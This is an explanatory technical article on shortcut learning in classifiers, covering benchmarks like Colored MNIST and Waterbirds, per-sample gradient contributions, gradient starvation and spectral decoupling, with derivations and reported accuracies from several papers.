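# Using per-sample gradients to detect and correct shortcut-dominated training

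## What are shortcuts, and which training samples reward them?

Shortcut learning is the tendency of a classifier to rely on a feature that predicts the label in its training data but not in general. Image classifiers have recognised horses by a copyright tag in the corner of the photo, and pneumonia by the markers that particular hospitals leave on their X-rays. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, count simplicity bias and the Clever Hans effect among the many names for this behaviour, and complain that researchers who use one name mostly cite others who use it too. Clever Hans was a horse that appeared to do arithmetic but was responding to signals unrelated to the sums. Some remedies use the gradients of individual training samples, which determine how much each sample changes the model. If most of the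 change comes from samples that the shortcut already explains, the training procedure can give those samples less weight.

Colored MNIST is the usual toy example. MNIST is a set of grey images of handwritten digits, 60,000 of them for training. To make the coloured version, researchers assign a colour to each digit and tint most images accordingly, so that, for example, most 0s are red and most 1s are yellow. A model trained on these images can use the colour, ignore the shape, and be right nearly every time, but it may then classify a red 8 as a 0.

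Colour is the *shortcut* here, and shape is the *intrinsic feature*, which defines the digit. A red 0 is a *bias-aligned* sample because the shortcut alone would classify it correctly, and a green 0 is a *bias-conflicting* sample because the shortcut alone would misclassify it. The *bias ratio* ρ is the share of training samples that are bias-aligned. *Delving into Identify-Emphasize Paradigm for Combating Unknown Bias* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2023) uses ratios between 95% and 99.5% in most of its experiments. At 99%, only 600 of the 60,000 training images conflict with the shortcut, which is six or seven for each wrong pairing of digit and colour. *Mitigating Dataset Bias by Using Per-Sample Gradient* (Ahn, Kim and Yun, 2022) instead uses ρ for the bias-conflicting share, so a ρ of 1% in that paper is equivalent to 99% in other papers.

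The formal definitions come from *Learning from Failure* (Nam, Cha and colleagues, 2020). A dataset is biased if some attribute $a_b$ other than the target leaves almost no uncertainty about the label $y$, written $H(y|a_b) \approx 0$, and if a model can settle on a decision rule that uses this attribute. "Aligned" and "conflicting" therefore describe an image's relation to a rule. The same green 0 would be aligned in a dataset where most 0s were green. Nam and colleagues found that such a correlation hurt a model only when the shortcut was easier to learn than the intended feature, as colour is easier to learn than shape.

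### How samples change a model

A neural network classifier with C classes turns an input x into C raw scores, the *logits*, written $f(x)[1], \dots, f(x)[C]$. The *softmax* function converts them into probabilities that add up to one:

$$p(c|x) = \frac{e^{f(x)[c]}}{\sum_{c'} e^{f(x)[c']}}$$

The usual measure of how wrong the model is on a training sample is the *cross-entropy* loss, $\ell = -\log p(y|x)$, where x is the input and y is its true label. The loss depends only on the probability the model assigns to the true label. If that probability is 0.99, the loss is about 0.01; if it is 0.01, the loss is about 4.6.

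Standard training, which the literature calls empirical risk minimisation or ERM, looks for the parameters θ with the lowest average loss over all N training samples, each counted equally:

$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell(x_i, y_i; \theta)$$

Nothing in this objective favours shape over colour. On Colored MNIST at ρ = 99%, with all digits equally common, a model that uses only colour does best by giving probability 0.99 to the digit that usually has the image's colour and spreading the remaining 0.01 over the other nine. Its average loss is then 0.078, against 2.30 for a model that gives every digit the same probability, so colour alone removes about 97% of the loss. Nearly nine-tenths of the remaining loss comes from the 1% of images that conflict with the shortcut.

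Only those few conflicting images give the network a reason to learn shape rather than colour. On a bias-aligned image, reading the colour and reading the digit both give the right answer, so training rewards either one. *Signal Is Harder To Learn Than Bias* (2023) points out that only reading the digit is correct on both aligned and conflicting images. But a large network can also lower the loss by memorising the conflicting images one by one.

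In practice the computer lowers the loss by *gradient descent*. It draws a small random set of B samples, a *mini-batch*, and moves the parameters a short step in the direction that most reduces the loss on that batch:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \frac{\eta}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B} \nabla_\theta\, \ell(x_i, y_i; \theta)$$

The learning rate η sets the length of the step. Each term $\nabla_\theta\, \ell(x_i, y_i; \theta)$ is a *per-sample gradient*, a list with one entry per parameter that gives the rate at which that sample's loss changes with that parameter. The step is the average of these lists, so a sample with a large gradient can move the model more than a sample with a small one. Zhao and colleagues used batches of 256 on Colored MNIST. At ρ = 99%, such a batch contains two or three conflicting images on average, and some contain none.

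The gradient of a sample's loss with respect to all of a network's parameters can have millions of entries. The gradient with respect to the logits takes much less computation and has only C entries, one per class. The *gradient contribution* of a sample is the sum of the absolute values of these C entries. For cross-entropy loss, it equals 2 − 2p, where p is the probability the network gives to the true label.

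### The test beds

A handful of datasets recur throughout this literature, including Colored MNIST and Corrupted CIFAR-10. Corrupted CIFAR-10 is built the same way as Colored MNIST, but from 50,000 small photographs of ten kinds of object, with a type of image damage in place of colour. One of its two versions uses effects such as snow, fog and pixelation. The other, usually called the second set, uses kinds of noise and blur, and its tenth "corruption" leaves the images unchanged.

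Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues created the Waterbirds dataset in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019) by cutting birds out of one photograph collection and pasting them onto scenery from another. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds appear over water and 95% of the landbirds over land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) also reports results on a version with corrected labels.

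The shortcut in CelebA, a dataset of celebrity portraits, occurs naturally. The task is to classify hair as blond or not, and gender serves as the shortcut because only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images show blond men. Zhao and colleagues use modified versions of Waterbirds and CelebA with the same number of images in each class, and their CelebA has ρ = 99%. Their results on these two datasets are not comparable with results on the originals.

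CivilComments is the only text dataset in the group. It holds about 450,000 online comments, which a model must classify as toxic or non-toxic. The shortcut is the mention of a demographic identity, such as Muslim, Black or female. Most of these datasets are still in use; *Bias In, Bias Out?* (De Moura Matos, Sad Saoud and colleagues, 2026) evaluates on Corrupted CIFAR-10, CelebA, CivilComments and two datasets related to Colored MNIST.

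### Measuring what a model has learned

Ordinary test accuracy is misleading when the test data contain the same shortcut as the training data, as they usually do when both come from the same collection. Researchers therefore sort the test samples into groups, one for each combination of label and shortcut value (four in Waterbirds). *Worst-group accuracy* is the model's lowest accuracy on any group. *Unbiased accuracy* is the accuracy on test data in which shortcut and label are independent or, if no such data exist, the unweighted average of the group accuracies.

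Multi-Color MNIST shows the difference clearly. Each image has two background colours that correlate with the digit, the left at ρ = 99% and the right at ρ = 95%. An image can therefore be aligned with one shortcut and conflict with the other. De Moura Matos and colleagues report a model's accuracy on each of the four combinations after standard training. The training shares in the table follow from the two bias ratios, assuming the colours vary independently for a given digit.

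| Left colour | Right colour | Share of training images | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| aligned | aligned | 94.05% | 100.0% |
| aligned | conflicting | 4.95% | 97.2% |
| conflicting | aligned | 0.95% | 30.3% |
| conflicting | conflicting | 0.05% | 5.2% |

This model would score about 99.2% on a test set mixed in the same proportions as the training set, but its unbiased accuracy is 58.2% and its worst-group accuracy is 5.2%. The worst-group accuracy is below the 10% expected from random guessing because both colours in that group are associated with a wrong digit.

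Zhao and colleagues report a starker case with a single shortcut. On the second Corrupted CIFAR-10 set at ρ = 99%, standard training produced a model with 99.6% accuracy on bias-aligned test images and 20.6% unbiased accuracy. With ten classes and independent corruptions, one test image in ten is aligned by chance, so the model must have been right on only about 12% of the conflicting ones. Nam and colleagues measured 12.1% in their own run of the same experiment. When Zhao and colleagues trained on data without the correlation, accuracy on aligned images was 79.5%, which is roughly how well this kind of network can recognise the objects. The model trained with the correlation scored twenty points higher because it was recognising the corruption.

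The pattern also holds outside the toy datasets, though it is less dramatic. Sagawa and colleagues found that standard training reached 97.3% average accuracy on Waterbirds but 60.0% on the worst group; for CelebA the figures were 94.8% and 41.1%. These gaps did not appear in training accuracy, which was at least 99.9% even for the worst group. The networks had fitted their few conflicting training images but learned nothing from them that carried over to new images. *WILDS* (2020), a collection of datasets for testing models under changed conditions, reports 92.2% average accuracy and 56.0% worst-group accuracy for standard training on CivilComments.

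Average accuracy on Waterbirds depends on how the groups are weighted. The test set splits each kind of bird evenly between land and water backgrounds, but Sagawa and colleagues weight the groups by their shares of the training set before averaging, which raises the average. In *Distributionally Robust Post-hoc Classifiers under Prior Shifts* (2023), standard training scores 98.1% with training-set weights, 88.1% with equal weights and 70.7% on the worst group. That worst-group figure is ten points higher than Sagawa and colleagues' for nominally the same experiment. Some of the difference may be noise, since worst-group results varied by more than three points between runs.

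Baselines on Colored MNIST vary even more. At ρ = 99%, standard training has an unbiased accuracy of 50.3% in Nam and colleagues, 60.7% in Zhao and colleagues and 79.1% in Ahn and colleagues. Ahn and colleagues used small convolutional networks, which suit images better than the fully connected networks in the other two papers, and differences in colouring and training may also matter. A method's gain over the baseline in its own paper is therefore more informative than a comparison of raw scores across papers.

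### What a method may know about the shortcut

Some debiasing methods require a bias label for every training sample, such as the colour of each digit or the background behind each bird. These labels make it simple to sort the data into groups and give the smaller groups more weight. But someone has to produce them, and Delzer and Bender note that they are rarely available in practice.

Other methods require knowing only the type of bias. If engineers suspect that a network relies on texture, they can build a second network that sees only small patches of each image, and so must rely mostly on texture, and then train the main network to differ from it. This avoids the labelling, but someone still has to spot the problem first, and Ahn and colleagues doubt that people can foresee which biases a large dataset scraped from the web will contain.

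Methods for unknown bias assume neither bias labels nor knowledge of the bias type. They infer which samples are bias-conflicting from how a model behaves on them, typically with the help of a second model trained to rely on the shortcut. They still assume that the shortcut is easier to learn than the intended features. Nam and colleagues describe this as yes-or-no knowledge that is much easier to obtain than labels.

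Researchers can also use knowledge of the bias when they choose settings or decide when to stop training. They tune methods for Waterbirds on a validation set with balanced backgrounds, and Sagawa and colleagues acknowledge that tuning on a skewed one would probably be harder and noisier. Zhao and colleagues observe that papers on unknown bias often report the best result from any point in training. Finding that point requires unbiased test data, which a user who doesn't know the bias would not have. They call some of the resulting numbers, including several in their own comparison, "excessively optimistic", so they also report accuracy at the end of training. On their version of CelebA, the method of Nam and colleagues scores 84.4% at its best point and 61.0% at the end.

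## How do gradients show which samples are driving training?

A sample's gradient contribution, 2 − 2p, depends only on a probability, p, that the network already computes. In *Combating Unknown Bias with Effective Bias-Conflicting Scoring and Gradient Alignment*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2023) add up these contributions separately for bias-aligned and bias-conflicting samples, then compare the totals to judge which kind of sample dominates training. The comparison is informative early in training but easy to misread later. *Delving into Identify-Emphasize Paradigm* is an extension of this paper.

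### From the loss to 2 − 2p

With the softmax written out, the cross-entropy loss has two terms, the score of the true label and a sum over all classes:

$$\ell = -f(x)[y] + \log \sum_{c'} e^{f(x)[c']}$$

Differentiating the second term with respect to the score of class c gives p(c|x). The first term adds −1 for the true class and nothing for the others, so

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial f(x)[c]} = p(c|x) - \mathbb{1}[c = y]$$

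where $\mathbb{1}[c = y]$ is 1 for the true label and 0 for every other class. A list with a single 1 in it like this is a *one-hot* label. The logit gradient is therefore the network's probabilities minus the probabilities of a perfect answer. Suppose there are three classes, the first is correct, and the network gives them 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The gradient is (−0.3, 0.2, 0.1). Gradient descent moves against it, which raises the first score and lowers the other two.

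The true class falls short of certainty by 1 − p, and the wrong classes share exactly that amount between them. The sum of absolute values, known as the *L1 norm*, is then

$$g(x,y) = (1-p) + \sum_{c \neq y} p(c|x) = 2 - 2p$$

which is 0.6 in the example. It runs from 0, when the network is certain and right, to 2, when it is certain and wrong.

Since p equals $e^{-\ell}$, the gradient contribution is also $2(1 - e^{-\ell})$. At any given moment, it ranks samples in the same order as their losses, so it adds no information about a single sample beyond its loss. But the gradient contribution can't exceed 2, while the loss has no upper limit, so a few very wrong predictions can dominate a sum of losses more easily than a sum of gradient contributions. When p falls from 0.01 to 0.0001, for example, the loss doubles, but the gradient contribution rises only from 1.98 to 1.9998.

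### Group totals and single samples

The pull of a group depends on its size as well as on how badly the network does on each member. Zhao and colleagues therefore compute two totals for every mini-batch, one over the set A of bias-aligned samples and one over the set K of bias-conflicting samples:

$$G_A = \sum_{i \in A} (2 - 2p_i), \qquad G_K = \sum_{j \in K} (2 - 2p_j)$$

At a bias ratio of 98%, a batch of 256 Colored MNIST images contains about 251 aligned images and 5 conflicting ones. An untrained network gives every digit a probability of roughly 0.1, so each image contributes a gradient magnitude of 1.8. These add up to 451.8 for the aligned images and 9.0 for the conflicting ones, a ratio of about 50 to 1 that comes entirely from the number of images in each group.

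In the first four rows of the table, the network has learned only colour. It assigns the probability in the second column to the digit that matches the colour and spreads the rest evenly over the other nine digits.

| State of the network | p, aligned | p, conflicting | One aligned image | One conflicting image | Aligned total | Conflicting total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.10 | 0.10 | 1.80 | 1.80 | 451.8 | 9.0 |
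| Colour half learned | 0.50 | 0.056 | 1.00 | 1.89 | 251.0 | 9.4 |
| Colour mostly learned | 0.90 | 0.011 | 0.20 | 1.98 | 50.2 | 9.9 |
| Colour fully learned | 0.98 | 0.002 | 0.04 | 2.00 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| Conflicting images memorised | 0.999 | 0.95 | 0.002 | 0.10 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

In the third row, each conflicting image contributes ten times as much as an aligned one, but the aligned images' total contribution is still five times larger. Comparing only single samples would therefore misidentify which group dominates training. In the fourth row, each conflicting image contributes fifty times as much as an aligned one, which offsets the smaller number of conflicting images and makes the two totals equal.

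The two totals are level at a confidence of 0.98 because that is the bias ratio, which is the best confidence for a network that uses only colour. At 0.99, the totals would be 5 and 10, and the conflicting images would push the confidence back down. The totals are level at 0.98 even though the network has learned nothing about shape and misclassifies every conflicting image. In the last row they are level again because the network has memorised five images, which it can do without learning anything about shape.

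The conflicting images have large gradients because the network relies on colour. Their rarity alone would not be enough to produce large gradients, as Ahn and colleagues showed by swapping the roles of the two features. They trained a network to name the colour, with digit shape as the correlated feature, at ρ = 99.5%. Shape is harder to learn than colour, so it made a poor shortcut. When they divided the range of gradient norms into ten equal bins, the lowest bin held 99.6% of the aligned images but also 78% of the conflicting ones, and hardly any conflicting image had a notably large gradient.

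Single batches are noisy because the conflicting total depends on the few conflicting images that happen to be drawn. The calculation also assumes that someone, or another method, has already sorted the samples into the two kinds.

### The totals during standard training

Zhao and colleagues tracked both totals while training a small fully connected network on Colored MNIST for 200 epochs, or passes through the training data. Under standard training, the aligned total was much larger than the conflicting total at first, and the network quickly learned to rely on colour, which is easy to learn and predicts the correct label for nearly every image. The gap later shrank, much as it does in the table.

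The network did not recover when the gap shrank. At ρ = 98%, its unbiased accuracy was 73.6% at the best epoch and 73.5% at the last. At ρ = 99.5%, it was 45.4% and 43.2%. The same architecture can reach higher accuracy, since it finished at 88.6% for ρ = 98% when Zhao and colleagues used the true bias labels to rebalance the two totals at every step.

They call the totals a useful "barometer" of training, but the totals describe only the current step. A network that has already built its internal features around colour can reduce the remaining loss by memorising the exceptions, even when the remaining gradient is split more evenly.

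Small gradient totals at the end of training are not reassuring either. *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (Kumar, 2026) reports that once training has converged, loss no longer separates aligned samples from conflicting ones. Gradient contribution is a function of the loss, so it must fail at the same point. Kumar instead applied a fixed disturbance to the inputs and counted how often the prediction flipped. Predictions on conflicting samples flipped far more often. Kumar argues that the network handles aligned samples with a shared rule but fits each conflicting sample through its own peculiarities, which makes those fits fragile. Rebalancing the data with the samples found this way raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 57.3% to 80.8%.

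The shape of the curves also depends on the learning rate, which Zhao and colleagues set to 0.001. In *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025) found that large learning rates make the logits grow fast while the network still relies on the shortcut. The network then becomes extremely confident, even on the conflicting samples it gets wrong. For two classes, they prove that multiplying all logits by a growing factor k shrinks the losses on aligned samples exponentially, while the losses on conflicting samples grow in proportion to k. In the table, this means the network overshoots the fourth row and the conflicting samples dominate the gradient.

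This takeover seems to improve unbiased accuracy, which rose across several datasets with the peak share of the batch loss that came from conflicting samples during training. On Colored MNIST at ρ = 97.5%, changing the learning rate moved the unbiased accuracy of ResNet-18, an 18-layer image network, between 68.3% and 91.5%. For a fully connected network, closer to the one Zhao and colleagues used, the range was only 72.7% to 76.1%. Their curves for standard training may therefore not apply to deeper networks with larger learning rates.

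Barsbey and colleagues also compared the average losses of the two kinds of sample. On Colored MNIST and on Double MNIST, where a brighter digit next to the target serves as the shortcut, the low-learning-rate networks had more even losses, although they were more biased. Comparing losses late in training can therefore favour the worse network, which makes it a poor basis for choosing between two models.

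### Logits, last layer or all parameters

The logit gradient is only part of what changes a network. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to the parameters θ is

$$\nabla_\theta\, \ell = \sum_{c} \big(p(c|x) - \mathbb{1}[c=y]\big)\, \nabla_\theta f(x)[c]$$

The first factor is the error in each probability, and the second is how sensitive each score is to the parameters. Zhao and colleagues' measure uses only the errors.

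The last layer multiplies a list of features h, computed by the earlier layers, by a matrix of weights W. The L1 norm of the gradient with respect to W is (2 − 2p) times the L1 norm of h, so a last-layer measure is the logit measure scaled by the size of the sample's features. Kirsch (2023), in *Does 'Deep Learning on a Data Diet' reproduce?*, derives the corresponding result for the *L2 norm*, the square root of the sum of squares, in a one-layer classifier, where h is the image itself.

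Ahn and colleagues draw training samples with probability proportional to each sample's gradient norm. They use only the last layer's gradient because gradients for the whole network would take too much computation and memory. Even so, a run on Colored MNIST took about 34 minutes when they computed the norms once and nearly three hours when they recomputed them every epoch. Zhao and colleagues can update their statistic at every step because p is available as soon as the network makes its prediction.

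Two earlier scores come from research on discarding training data. Paul, Ganguli and Dziugaite (2021), in *Deep Learning on a Data Diet*, wanted to know which images a network could do without. Their *GraNd* score is the L2 norm of the sample's gradient over all parameters, averaged over separate training runs. Their *EL2N* score replaces the full gradient with the error in the probabilities:

$$\text{GraNd} = \mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla_\theta\, \ell(x,y)\|_2, \qquad \text{EL2N} = \mathbb{E}\,\|p(\cdot|x) - \text{onehot}(y)\|_2$$

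The two scores are proportional if the sensitivities of different logits are roughly orthogonal and similar in size across classes and images. In experiments by Paul and colleagues, the approximation became accurate after a few epochs. They could remove half of the CIFAR-10 training set without losing accuracy by keeping the images with the highest EL2N scores. They averaged scores over ten runs; scores from a single network worked less well. Gradient contribution is closely related to EL2N, but Zhao and colleagues compute it from one network at one step and use it to compare groups.

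The original version of the paper also reported that GraNd could identify important images before any training. Kirsch could not reproduce this and traced it to a software bug that loaded the latest trained network instead of the untrained one. Paul and colleagues have since corrected the paper. Kirsch found that in an untrained network, the gradient norm mostly tracks the norm of the input image and is no better than chance for choosing data. The first row of the table shows a similar limit for detecting shortcuts, since gradient size cannot show what a network relies on until the network has learned something.

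The choice between L1 and L2 matters less, but they are not interchangeable when there are more than two classes. The L1 norm depends only on p. The L2 norm also depends on how the network distributes the probability it gives to wrong classes, and is larger when that probability is concentrated on one class than when it is spread over many. For a conflicting image in the table, L1 rises 11% between the first and fourth rows, from 1.80 to 2.00. L2 rises 47%, from 0.95 to 1.40, because the network has gone from undecided to confidently wrong. This makes L2 somewhat better at picking out individual samples that the network gets wrong because of a shortcut.

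Ahn and colleagues compared four versions of the last-layer norm as sampling weights: L1, L2, the largest single entry, and the square of L2. All four improved unbiased accuracy, but the squared version improved it least. Squaring magnifies the differences between samples. In the fourth row, the L2 norm of the logit gradient is 66 times as large for a conflicting image as for an aligned one, and its square is about 4,400 times as large.

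Ahn and colleagues also tried sampling by loss. At ρ = 99.5% on Colored MNIST, this led to 30.6% unbiased accuracy, compared with 96.9% for sampling by gradient norm. They conclude that the gradient norm is better at distinguishing the two kinds of sample. But the logit part of the norm ranks samples in much the same order as the loss does, so the difference must come largely from the spacing of the scores or from the feature sizes that enter the last-layer norm.

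### Adding lengths and adding vectors

A training step adds the gradients themselves, as vectors. The totals $G_A$ and $G_K$ add up their lengths. The length of a sum is never greater than the sum of the lengths,

$$\Big\|\sum_i g_i\Big\| \le \sum_i \|g_i\|$$

and it can be much smaller. Suppose a batch has 256 gradients, each with an L2 norm of 1. Their lengths always add up to 256. The length of their sum is 256 if they all point the same way, 16 if they are all at right angles to one another, and 0 if they cancel in pairs.

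*Gradient Diversity* (2017) measures this effect with a ratio, as part of an analysis of how large a mini-batch can usefully be:

$$\Delta = \frac{\sum_i \|g_i\|_2^2}{\big\|\sum_i g_i\big\|_2^2}$$

*GIFT* (2026), a paper on training reasoning models, calculates the ratio for three cases. It is 1/n for n identical gradients, 1 for gradients at right angles to one another, and greater than 1 when the gradients oppose one another on balance. Two batches with the same totals $G_A$ and $G_K$ could have ratios anywhere in this range.

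Logit gradients can sum to zero while the network is learning fast. In an untrained network with ten equally common digits, the score for 0 has a gradient of −0.9 on each image of a 0 and +0.1 on each of the other images, which are nine times as numerous, so the gradients cancel. The same holds for every other digit. Yet the L1 lengths of the per-image gradients add up to 461 for a batch of 256. The network still learns because each logit gradient acts on the weights through the features of its own image. The red 0s raise the score for 0 through weights that respond to red, and the yellow 1s leave most of those weights unchanged. Checking whether the gradients really cancel therefore requires the parameter gradients.

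The same distinction limits what equal totals can prove. Let $v_A$ and $v_K$ be the sums, as vectors, of the parameter gradients of all aligned and all conflicting training samples. Standard training has reached a *stationary point* when the overall gradient is zero:

$$v_A + v_K = 0, \quad \text{so} \quad \|v_A\| = \|v_K\|$$

At a stationary point, the summed gradients of the two groups are equal in size and opposite in direction. This holds at every stationary point, including the one where the network uses only colour, so it doesn't show whether the model is biased. The summed gradient lengths can differ between the groups, because gradients may also cancel within a group, although in the colour-only example they are within 2% of each other. A network large enough to fit every training image can also reach a stationary point by driving each gradient to nearly zero. The Waterbirds networks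 of Sagawa and colleagues fitted almost all of their training images but still misclassified 40% of the worst test group, and they probably ended up with small summed gradient lengths for both groups.

A large imbalance at the start of training is therefore much better evidence than a small one at the end. Even the early imbalance measures only potential influence. Paul and colleagues show that when a sample is removed from a training step, the rate at which any other sample's loss falls can change by at most a constant times the norm of the removed sample's parameter gradient. A sample with a small gradient therefore cannot have much effect on the others, but they note that large gradients can cancel, so a sample with a large gradient may have little effect too. The bound carries over to the logit version only if the sensitivities which that version leaves out are of similar size in both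 groups.

The statistic also doesn't show the reason for an error. A mislabelled image can have as large a gradient as a bias-conflicting one. When Paul and colleagues trained on a 40% subset of CIFAR-10, the best subset left out about 500 of the highest-scoring images, and the more labels they corrupted, the more high-scoring images the best subset left out.

The most serious limitation of the gradient contribution, 2 − 2p, is that it ignores the gradient's direction. A red 0 and a green 0 with the same p have the same contribution. Training on the red 0 strengthens every feature that can raise the score for 0, including both redness and roundness. Training on the green 0 also strengthens roundness, but it works against the association between green and the digit that is usually green. Barsbey and colleagues analyse an idealised network in which separate parts compute the intrinsic feature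 and the shortcut, and the intrinsic part has already settled. As the network's confidence grows, almost all of the gradient from misclassified conflicting samples falls on the shortcut part. The value 2 − 2p would be the same if that gradient fell on weights that memorised the image. Telling these cases apart requires comparing the parameter gradients themselves, as methods that score the disparity between whole groups do.

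## Why do bias-aligned samples take over training first?

Bias-aligned samples have much more influence early in training because they are numerous, their gradients push the network toward the same shortcut, and the shortcut is often easier to learn than the intrinsic feature. The first two reasons alone would not make a network learn colour rather than shape, since both also apply to shape.

### Numbers, agreement and ease

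A simplified Colored MNIST separates the three causes. Suppose a single-layer network has ten on-off inputs, one per colour, and ρ is 99%. In 1,000 images, with all digits and colours equally common, 99 are red 0s and one is a red image of another digit. Before training, the network gives every digit probability 0.1, so each red 0 pushes the weight from "red" to the label 0 up by 0.9 and the other red image pushes it down by 0.1, for a net push of 89.0. Almost nothing cancels, because the red 0s all push the same weight in the same direction. A green 0 pushes up the weight from "green" to 0, but the 99 green images of some other digit outweigh it.

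If the network were given shape in the same form, as an input that is on for every 0 and off for everything else, all 100 images of a 0 would push its weight up, for a total of 90. Shape would have a slight lead over colour because it matches the label on every image.

Real images contain no such input. Handwritten 0s differ in slant, width and position, so the network has to combine many pixels to recognise them, whereas red images are all red in much the same way. Colour is therefore easier to learn, and the network learns it first. This fits the finding of Nam and colleagues that a correlation does harm only when the shortcut is easier to learn than the intended feature.

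Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues (2018), in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks*, derived how frequency and input strength affect learning speed. They studied a network with one hidden layer and two classes, each consisting of copies of a single vector. If $p_1$ is the share of samples in class 1, the times the network needs to reach a given confidence on each class satisfy

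$$\frac{t_2}{t_1} \approx \frac{\|x_1\|}{\|x_2\|}\cdot\frac{p_1}{1-p_1}$$

A class nine times as common as the other is learned nine times sooner, and so is a class whose vector is nine times as long. Vector length is a rough proxy for how easy a class is to learn, and its effect weakens in deeper networks. The derivation also assumes that the two classes activate different neurons from the start, which removes most of the difficulty of real training.

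### Gradient starvation

The formula compares two classes, but colour and shape occur in the same image. When features occur together, one that the network learns early removes the gradient the network would have used to learn the others. Tachet des Combes and colleagues introduced the term *gradient starvation* for this effect.

In their model, every sample of a class contains feature 1, and a share q of them also contains feature 2. Neither feature ever appears in the other class, so both are perfectly reliable. Let $w_1$ and $w_2$ be the network's weights on the two features and z its output weight. Their rates of change are

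$$w_1' = q\,\frac{z}{1+e^{z(w_1+w_2)}} + (1-q)\,\frac{z}{1+e^{z w_1}}, \qquad w_2' = q\,\frac{z}{1+e^{z(w_1+w_2)}}$$

For a sample with both features, the fraction $1/(1+e^{z(w_1+w_2)})$ equals $1 - p$, which is half the sample's gradient contribution. As $w_1$ grows, this fraction shrinks, so $w_2$ grows more slowly even if it is still close to zero.

Suppose training stops once the network gives every sample of the class a probability of at least 1 − δ. The probability it then gives to a sample containing only feature 2 is at most

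$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-q\log\frac{1-\delta}{\delta}}}$$

At a required confidence of 99.99%, this bound is 72% when q = 0.1 and 52%, barely above chance, when q = 0.01. For the bound to reach 90% when q = 0.01, training would have to continue until δ was below $10^{-95}$.

The theorem's mechanism carries over to Colored MNIST. Whichever feature the network learns sooner lowers 1 − p, which reduces the gradient available for learning everything else in the image. The theorem itself does not transfer directly, because the intrinsic feature, shape, is the more common one in this dataset, so going by frequency alone, shape should suppress the learning of colour.

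Tachet des Combes and colleagues also brightened every dog picture and darkened every cat picture in a standard dataset, then trained a deep network on the result. The network scored 100% on test images altered in the same way and 43.2% on the originals. They attribute the gap to the frequency of the brightness cue, but brightness is also much simpler than whiskers or ears, so the experiment can't separate the two explanations. The training set also contained no conflicting images, so nothing in it penalised the shortcut.

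*Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki et al., 2020) formalises the role of feature strength. Its opening example has no spurious feature. A two-layer network with 500 hidden units learns to separate two curved clusters of points in a plane. When no straight line can separate the clusters, the network learns a curved boundary that uses both coordinates. When the points are shifted slightly so that a straight line fits between the clusters with a small margin, the network uses only the horizontal coordinate. It reaches almost zero loss, but its boundary runs very close to the data. Longer training, weight decay, dropout and a different optimiser all failed to restore the curved boundary.

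The theory treats the network as linear in its parameters, an approximation that holds for extremely wide networks whose parameters hardly move. The outputs are then $\hat{y} = \Phi_0\theta$, where each row of $\Phi_0$ contains the derivatives of one sample's output with respect to the parameters at the start of training. With the labels ±1 on the diagonal of a matrix Y, a singular value decomposition gives

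$$Y\Phi_0 = U S V^\top, \qquad z = U^\top Y \hat{y}$$

Each column of V is a "feature". The matching entry $s_j$ of S is its strength, U records how much of it each sample contains, and $z_j$ is the network's response to it. Feature 1 starves feature 2 if making feature 1 stronger lowers the trained network's response to feature 2:

$$\frac{\mathrm{d}z_2^*}{\mathrm{d}s_1^2} < 0$$

The main theorem establishes this inequality for a linearised network with two classes, cross-entropy loss and weight decay, when $s_1^2 > s_2^2$ and the two features are coupled. The features are coupled when each block of samples contains mostly one feature and a small amount of the other.

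The proof gives each training sample a variable that equals 1 − p at the optimum, where p is the probability the network assigns to the correct label. The trained parameters are a sum over the samples, each weighted by its variable, so a sample that the strong feature already classifies correctly adds little to the final network.

The theorem compares fully trained networks and does not describe the order in which one network learns features, so it has less to do with timing than its name suggests. Its features are mathematical directions, which may not correspond to separate properties such as colour and shape. The theory also does not distinguish spurious features from useful ones. Pezeshki and colleagues point out that starvation may protect a network from overfitting when the strong feature remains predictive in the test data.

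### Spectral decoupling

The remedy they propose, *spectral decoupling*, replaces weight decay with a penalty on the logits:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_i \log\left(1+e^{-y_i\hat{y}_i}\right) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i \hat{y}_i^2$$

Large logits now cost something, so the network can't become so confident on the aligned samples that their gradients vanish. In the linearised theory the penalty also removes the coupling between samples. Writing $\alpha_i$ for the value that equals 1 − p at the optimum,

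$$\dot{\alpha}_i = \eta\left(\log\frac{1-\alpha_i}{\alpha_i} - \frac{\alpha_i}{\lambda}\right)$$

This equation involves no other sample, and its equilibrium is the same for every sample. With λ = 0.01, the equilibrium is about 0.034, so the network ends up giving the true label a probability of about 96.6% on every training image. The network can reach that probability on a conflicting image just as well by memorising the image as by using its shape, which is a reason to doubt that the penalty alone will favour shape.

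In the original experiments, Pezeshki and colleagues tested spectral decoupling on a two-class Colored MNIST in which a quarter of the labels were wrong and colour matched the label on 80% to 90% of training images, but only 10% of test images. Standard training reached 23.7% test accuracy, spectral decoupling 68.4%, and a network trained on grey images 73.0%. The network trained with spectral decoupling had still learned colour. On images that showed only a misleading colour, both it and the standard network were right 9.4% of the time, but its predictions were much less confident, so shape could outweigh colour when both were present. On CelebA, a variant of the spectral decoupling penalty raised worst-group accuracy from 40.4% to 83.2%.

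In the comparison by Zhao and colleagues, the gains all but disappeared. These are some of their unbiased accuracies at the best epoch:

| Dataset | ρ | Standard training | Spectral decoupling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 95% | 85.7% | 86.7% |
| Colored MNIST | 99% | 60.7% | 59.7% |
| Colored MNIST | 99.5% | 45.4% | 42.4% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10, second set | 99% | 20.6% | 20.0% |
| Waterbirds, modified | 95% | 77.1% | 76.8% |
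| CelebA, modified | 99% | 77.4% | 77.8% |

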